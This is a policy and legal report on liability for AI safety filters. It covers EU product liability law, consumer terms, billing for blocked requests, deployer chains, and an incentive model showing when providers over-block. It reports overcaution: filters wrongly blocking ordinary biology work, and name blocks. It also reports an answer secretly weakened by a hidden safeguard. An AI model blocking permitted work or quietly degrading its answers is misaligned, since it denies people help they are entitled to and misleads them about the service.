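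The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It defines software, including AI systems that run in the cloud, as a product. An older model may fall under it if its maker substantially modifies the model after that date.

The injured person has to prove only that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Courts consider its foreseeable uses and the needs of the group it is meant for, such as teenagers. Damage includes death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health.

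Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which might include a filter's classifier scores, and must presume a defect if the company fails to do so. If a case is so technical that proof is excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the claimant shows is likely, though the company can try to rebut the presumption. The company is also liable for defects in its updates, including any caused by loosening a filter after launch. It can't use its terms of service to avoid these duties.

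The main uncertainty is whether bad advice counts as a defect. The directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against an Austrian reader who had followed a newspaper's tip to leave grated horseradish on her skin for hours. The author had meant minutes. The court held that the newspaper was a product, but that the bad advice didn't make it defective. A chatbot provider will probably argue that the same reasoning applies to its answers. A claimant could respond that the defect was in the filter, which is software with a safety function. This argument seems good where a filter existed and failed, but weaker where the model simply got a fact wrong.

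The directive does very little for people when a filter wrongly blocks their answers, because it doesn't cover purely financial loss. Someone injured after a filter withheld a warning about mixing two medicines might have a claim, but the provider would argue that the injured person could have asked a pharmacist.

### What a wrongly blocked user can claim

The first obstacle to holding a provider responsible is its contract with the user. OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 offer its services "as is" and limit its liability to a user to $100 or the fees the user paid in the past year, whichever is greater. Most American users also agree to take disputes to individual arbitration. If 5,000 people each lose $5 to the same faulty filter, they lose $25,000 in total, but few would start an arbitration over $5, and the terms stop them from suing as a group.

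EU consumer law offers slightly more. A digital service has to match its description and do what a consumer can reasonably expect. Otherwise, the consumer can ask for a fix, a lower price or an end to the contract. A biology student who found in June that Fable 5 blocked ordinary homework might have asked for a lower price. Anthropic could answer that it had announced the limits, but a company generally needs the consumer's separate and express consent to depart from normal expectations.

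These rules cover only consumers, so a professional biologist who bought the same subscription for work can't use them, even though the blocks probably do the biologist more harm. Anthropic also says it doesn't recommend Fable for professional biology research, which makes it hard to argue that the company promised better service.

In the United States, a user would probably have a better consumer protection case over an answer that the provider secretly weakened than over a visible block. With the weakened answer, the user has paid for the best model and doesn't know they are getting less. Anthropic's hidden safeguard on Fable 5 came close to secret weakening, although the company had disclosed it in the system card.

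### Who pays for the blocked request?

The user may also have to pay for the block. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that a classifier stopped before any output, as Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers. By September the rules had changed:

| When the filter acts | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|
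| Before any output, for biology, AI development or copying the model's reasoning | The input |
| Before any output, for cybersecurity or anything else | Nothing |
| Partway through an answer | The input and the text written so far |
| A replacement model then answers | The replacement's answer as well, at its own rates |

At Fable 5's launch price, a wrongly blocked request with a 100,000-token report attached would cost $1 if it was blocked for biology and nothing if it was blocked for cybersecurity.

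Anthropic charges for blocks only in the categories with its lowest false positive rates, but many legitimate users may still pay. The biology filter blocks much dual-use work on purpose, so a vaccine researcher can be charged for a block that Anthropic doesn't count as a mistake.

Anthropic does cover most of one cost of switching models. Moving a conversation to another model normally requires processing all the earlier text again, at 1.25 to 2 times the usual input price. In June, Anthropic charged 10% of the usual price for this when a filter had forced the switch. Developers who managed the switch themselves had to claim the discount within five minutes and resend exactly the same conversation.

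These sums are small for most people. But charging for biology blocks removes a small financial reason to make that filter more precise, because the customer pays for the computation instead of the provider.

### Provider, cloud host, deployer and user

Suppose the pharmacist with the 40-page safety report uses a tool that a small software company built on Fable 5 and runs through Amazon Bedrock. Anthropic's filter wrongly triggers on the page about a toxin. Anthropic's own service offered an automatic fallback on request, but in June 2026 Bedrock didn't, so the company had to add the fallback to its own software.

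Bricken and colleagues list several ways this can go wrong. The developer has to include the fallback in every request, because no setting turns it on for a whole account. Developers often write separate code for a retry button and may forget the fallback there. The pharmacist's first attempt would then get an answer from Opus 4.8, but pressing "retry" for a better one would produce an error. If the filter acts while the model is writing an instruction to another program, that program may receive a fragment it can't read.

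The pharmacist has a contract with the software company and will blame it. The company is at fault for the retry button but not for the filter, whose threshold it can't change. Amazon controlled neither, but its service lacked the fallback. When Anthropic released its narrower biology filter in August, it updated its own services first and the cloud hosts later, so the software company's customers could have kept running into blocks that Anthropic's direct customers no longer saw.

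Deployers can also be held responsible for harmful or false output. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website, rejecting its argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

Plaintiffs may also sue companies other than the model's developer. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, sued Microsoft along with OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT intensified the son's paranoid delusions. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a parallel lawsuit over the deaths, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

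Under the EU directive, the maker of a finished product and the maker of a defective component can both be liable to the injured person for full compensation. The victim can choose whom to sue, and the companies can then divide the cost between themselves. It would be fairest to divide it by how much control each company had. A deployer that switched off an optional filter should pay for what got through, while the provider should pay if its classifier failed at the settings it recommended. Blame is harder to divide when a filter goes down and the request completes unfiltered, as Microsoft's documentation once described. Microsoft chose that default, but it also sent deployers a signal they could have checked.

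### Does unequal liability lead to over-blocking?

The rule for choosing from earlier in this report can show how liability affects a provider's choice. Blocking was worthwhile when the chance of harm, $p$, was greater than $B/(B + uH)$, where $B$ is the cost of a wrongful block and $uH$ is the harm that later review can't undo. Suppose the provider itself bears only a share $h$ of that harm and a share $b$ of the cost of wrongful blocks. If it considers only its own losses, it will block when

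$$p > \frac{bB}{bB + h\,uH}.$$

For the mild harm in the earlier example, $B = 1$ and $uH = 2$, so the right threshold was 33%. If the provider bears half the harm but only 5% of the loss from wrongful blocks, its threshold falls to about 5% and it blocks far too much. If it bears 1% of the harm but loses enough customers to bear 20% of the loss from wrongful blocks, its threshold rises to 91% and it blocks far too little. Providers therefore over-block when $h$ is greater than $b$. The law alone doesn't determine either share.

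There is some evidence that filters block too much. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever its reply would have included certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI over a false claim that he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name is an easy way to avoid defamation claims, but it also affects everyone who shares the name and anyone who wants to ask about them.

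Courts can also act quickly in favour of blocking. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her ex-boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. Within days a judge ordered that his account stay blocked, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The order may well have been right, but a wrongly banned user has no comparably quick way to get an account back.

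Companies can face equally strong pressure to loosen their filters. The Raines allege that OpenAI relaxed its rules on self-harm because refusals interrupted conversations it wanted to prolong. If that is true, OpenAI gave more weight to the risk of losing users' attention than to the risk of being sued. A company might do this partly because lawsuits are slow. The litigation over Adam Raine's death in April 2025 was still going on in December 2026, whereas a frustrated subscriber can cancel the same day. Competition also gave Anthropic a reason to narrow its biology filter, since researchers could take their work to a competitor.

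Political pressure on providers is inconsistent. Seven of the eight attorneys general who sued in October are Republicans, as *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports, and they want stronger protections. A Republican president, meanwhile, has ordered federal agencies not to buy models with ideological restrictions. A provider could satisfy both demands only if its filters could distinguish harmful answers from politically unwelcome ones.

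Providers therefore seem to over-block in areas where one missed harm could prompt government intervention, such as hacking and pathogens, and to under-block where a filter would interrupt popular uses, such as emotional support. Making them pay more for every missed harm would help reduce under-blocking but worsen over-blocking.

Liability can also discourage providers from looking for danger. Michigan Public (2026) reports that the families of the Tumbler Ridge victims base their negligence claims partly on OpenAI having flagged the shooter's account. In a case over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If courts hold companies liable for ignoring flags but excuse those that never looked, the safest legal strategy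 is to monitor less. Congress passed Section 230 partly to solve this problem, after a court treated an online service as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Courts could avoid recreating the problem by asking what a reasonable provider would have looked for.

### Accountability inside the company

A company can't correct these incentives if different teams handle the two errors. A safety team that answers for missed harms will argue for a stricter filter, and a sales team that hears about wrongful blocks will argue for a looser one. Each filter should have one named executive who has the power to change its threshold and answers for both error rates.

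That person needs a log of decisions. For each change to a filter, the log should record who approved it, what tests showed about both kinds of error, and why the company accepted the result. For flagged accounts, it should record what the reviewers recommended and who overruled them. Such a log might have settled whether OpenAI's executives rejected a referral before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. In *Raine*, it could show whether anyone saw the flags.

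Lawyers may advise a company against keeping records of a filter's errors, because plaintiffs can demand them. They may also worry about fixing the filter, since California courts let plaintiffs in strict liability cases use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier design was defective. But a company without records will struggle to prove that it weighed the risks carefully, and European courts may also presume that its product was defective.

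Publishing error rates carries a similar risk. If a provider reports that it misses 3% of harmful prompts, a plaintiff can quote that number, and a competitor that publishes nothing may look safer than it is. Regulators could remove that disadvantage by requiring every large provider to report the share of harmful requests it misses and the share of harmless ones it blocks, for each category and with the rules it applied. Publishing honest figures would also protect a provider against the charge in the eight states' lawsuits, because the provider would have told customers how often its safeguards fail.
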